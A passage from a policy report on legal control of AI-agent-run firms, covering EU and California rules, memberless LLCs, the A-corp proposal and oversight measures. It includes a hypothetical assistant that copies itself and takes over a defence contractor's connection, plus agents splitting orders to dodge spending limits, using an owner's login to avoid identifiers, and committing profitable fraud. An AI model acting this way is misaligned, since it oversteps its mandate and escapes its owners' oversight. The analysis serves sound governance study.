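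These duties don't apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). Mills reports that the content of the oversight duty has not changed (*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The EU delayed the rules partly because European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that companies need. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Raposo considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

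The listed uses include hiring and managing workers and assessing people for loans, so the rules could cover an agent like Mona when it recruits baristas for a Stockholm café, but not when it orders bread. Most steps of the business loop, including choosing products, finding suppliers, setting prices and reinvesting profits, are not on the list. The Act will protect some people from unsupervised decisions, but it was not designed to keep people in charge of firms.

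California has a narrower rule, which bars employers from letting AI alone discipline or fire workers (Hale, 2026, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). When Luna dismissed an employee in San Francisco, people reviewed the decision and carried it out, which might well satisfy such a rule.

### Companies with no members

Some lawyers think a company could already exist without any people behind it. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) starts from Bitcoin, a digital currency that software can hold and send without a bank account. A program that ran vending machines could in practice control its own wealth, but it would also need a legal form to sign contracts and own the machines.

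Bayern proposes the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible American form whose owners are called members. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder has it adopt an operating agreement, its internal rulebook, under which the company does whatever the software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment to the company.
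4. The founder leaves, so the company has no members.

The company would still have to obey the law, and others could sue it. If it didn't respond to a lawsuit, it would lose by default, so Bayern suggests that the founder could keep a lawyer on retainer from the start.

The fourth step is the disputed one. Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argues that courts would not let an LLC continue without members, since New York, for example, defines it as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition can't override the law's detailed rules, and that New York's own rules let an LLC survive without members in some situations. Virginia allows LLCs to start without members and sets no default limit on how long they can stay that way. Minnesota normally dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 consecutive days.

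Bayern shows that a company without members is conceivable. But lawmakers mostly had in mind temporary gaps in membership, or companies set up in advance and kept until a buyer needs one. A court could treat a company differently if it is meant to stay without members permanently.

Bayern's fallback, which is harder to block, is for the founder to create two LLCs, make each a member of the other and then leave both. Each company has a member, but no person is in charge. In a shorter piece, Bayern (2019) also considers a company with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. They would own the company but could almost never change what it does. Only one US state would have to accept such arrangements, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of its home state.

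In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts that this could work and finds it alarming. Nobody can imprison software, many states don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to a place with looser rules. States that compete for registration fees have little reason to tighten their rules. LoPucki therefore expects companies run by software to prosper first in crime. He also reports that most commentators at the time thought software as advanced as the best chess and Go programs could run profitable businesses. That was too optimistic, since much more capable agents lost money in all 15 companies that Andon Labs started in 2026.

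Founders also have little economic motive to leave their companies without members. A founder who leaves a profitable company gives up its profits, so most owners would rather keep the company and stop paying attention to it. Ordinary companies with inattentive owners are therefore likely to be much more common than companies with no members.

### The A-corp proposal

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, that AI agents would run and people would own. To explain why it is needed, they imagine a household that asks an AI assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the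 decision.

The law would have to connect an agent's act to a person, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. It would also have to identify which agents were pursuing the same goal, which they call thick identity, so that a penalty affects the ones that made the decision. They compare this to a Wal-Mart employee who attacks somebody. The employee could have chosen not to attack, but if Wal-Mart's managers could not have foreseen it, making only the company pay would be a poor deterrent.

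An A-corp could own property, make contracts and be a party to lawsuits. Its human owner would give a managing agent a secret digital key, and the manager could issue limited permissions, called tokens, to other agents. Suppose the lamp shop were an A-corp and its buying agent held a token to buy up to $6,000 of stock by Friday. The manufacturer would check the token against a public registry, and the $55,000 order would fail. If an order passed the check, the A-corp would have to honour it and could not blame a rogue sub-agent. Each action would leave a record that investigators could trace back to the owner.

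The argument about thick identity is more speculative. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, whatever they are. If a court takes $20,000 from an A-corp, its managing agents can achieve less, so they have a reason to avoid breaking the law. They also have a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that share control with agents whose goals conflict will waste their money and fail, and the survivors will tend to behave like single, consistent actors that respond to penalties.

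An A-corp can act consistently and still break the law, though. If a fraud would earn $50,000 and carries a 10% chance of a $100,000 penalty, an A-corp that commits it gains $40,000 on average. Competition could then favour the A-corps best at finding profitable crimes, unless penalties are large or detection is likely. The argument also assumes that agents plan far enough ahead for the risk of losing resources to affect their decisions.

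Arbel and colleagues would let owners keep limited liability, partly to encourage them to use A-corps. Courts could still make an owner pay more than she invested if she had committed fraud or given the company far too little money for its risks. They expect that governments would eventually have to make A-corps compulsory for agents that deal with the public, because some people can't check an agent's registration, such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot, and others, such as money launderers, don't want to. LoPucki fears that companies would move to lenient countries. To prevent this, governments could deny unregistered agents access to their markets and to computing power.

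One objection is that successful A-corps would accumulate wealth and hasten the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation would quite possibly go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds, and such taxes might do less damage than taxes on people, who may work less when their pay is taxed more. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors or allow an A-corp to grow only if it had a good safety record.

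This reply depends on governments continuing to respond to voters, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. A-corps would also make delegation more attractive, because an owner could hand a business to agents with a known limit on the owner's losses. Unlike Bayern's company with no members, an A-corp keeps a human owner who can take out the profits or close the company, but that protection could weaken. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might reward good AI managers by letting them spend some of the company's money on their own goals. Agents could then become customers in their own right without legally owning anything.

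### Matching measures to problems

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Likely way around it | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limits and reversible payments | Losses to the firm | Slower deals, and more risk for sellers | Splitting one order into many | Good for limiting losses, weak for improving decisions |
| Agent identifiers and activity logs | Actions that nobody can trace | Registration, checking and some loss of privacy | Using a person's account | Similar checks work on websites, but there is little evidence on agents |
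| Strict liability and insurance | Harm to outsiders | Higher prices and a barrier to small firms | Running agents through a company with few assets | Mostly theoretical for agents |
| Mandatory human sign-off | Major decisions that no person makes | Reviewers' time and delays | Signing without reading | Weak in experiments with frequent requests |
| Competition law and wider share ownership | Concentrated control | Lost savings from size, and the cost of buying shares | Growing without mergers, or issuing shares without votes | Useful against cartels and for sharing income, weak for sharing control |

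Spending limits cap losses even if an agent's judgement is poor. None of Andon Labs' 15 companies could lose much more than its starting $1,000. But a limit of $100 per payment won't stop an agent from placing 50 orders for $100 each, so the owner also needs a limit on the total. Reversible payments give her time to notice a bad one. If the lamp shop's bank held every payment for two days, she could cancel a transfer to a fraudster, but honest suppliers might charge for the wait. If they raised prices by 1%, a shop that bought $200,000 of stock a year would pay an extra $2,000 a year.

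Identifiers are technically feasible at scale. Arbel and colleagues point out that web browsers already verify sites' identities billions of times a day. These checks confirm who runs a site but not whether the operator is honest, and an agent's identifier would have the same limitation. An agent that logs in with its owner's password and clicks like a person may never have to show an identifier at all. The loss of privacy could be modest if a seller could see that an agent was registered but needed a legal order to learn who owned it.

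Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm even if it was careful, which closes the gap left by a rule based on carelessness. But limited liability weakens it, because the owners can lose only what the company has. Suppose a company has $50,000, and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million of damage. A $3,000 safety check would halve that risk, preventing an average of $5,000 of harm a year. But it would save the owners an average of only $250, so they skip it.

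Compulsory insurance could change their decision. Full cover would cost roughly $10,000 a year, or $5,000 with the check, so paying $3,000 for the check would save them about $2,000. This works only if the insurer can confirm that the company carries out the check. Insurers also have little experience of losses caused by agents, which makes it hard to set prices. A $10,000 premium could also keep small firms out of the market, which would help large ones.

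Competition law can do little about 200 independent shops that follow the same supplier's agent. Regulators could require firms to disclose which supplier's agents make their decisions, but this would add paperwork and wouldn't show how much the firms' staff change those decisions. As for wider ownership, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, but the recipients don't decide what the companies in the fund do.

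Mandatory sign-off is the only measure in the table that directly requires a person to take part in a decision. But that person can end up taking the blame without having any real say. Suppose a law requires a named employee to approve every supplier contract above $10,000 and makes that employee personally liable for careless approvals. A retailer gives the job to a former buyer, who receives 40 contracts a day and has 12 minutes for each. The agent has already chosen the supplier and agreed on the terms. He can't see the other offers or reopen negotiations, and if he refuses to sign, the shelves will be empty and he will have to explain why to his manager.

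Suppose the law requires a person to approve contracts prepared by a retailer's AI agent, and the retailer hires an employee to do this. He misses a clause on page 23 of a lamp contract that lets the manufacturer skip a battery test. A lamp sets fire to a customer's house, and a court fines him because he signed the contract. He had the right to refuse, but the retailer chose the agent, the deadline and his workload. By paying one salary, the retailer has complied with the law and moved some of its legal risk to an employee.

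A better rule would make the retailer liable first and limit how many contracts one person may approve in a day. It would also let that person see the rejected offers and delay a deal without being punished. If each contract took an hour to approve, the retailer would need five people for the same 40 contracts, and it would have a strong incentive to split large orders into contracts for $9,900.
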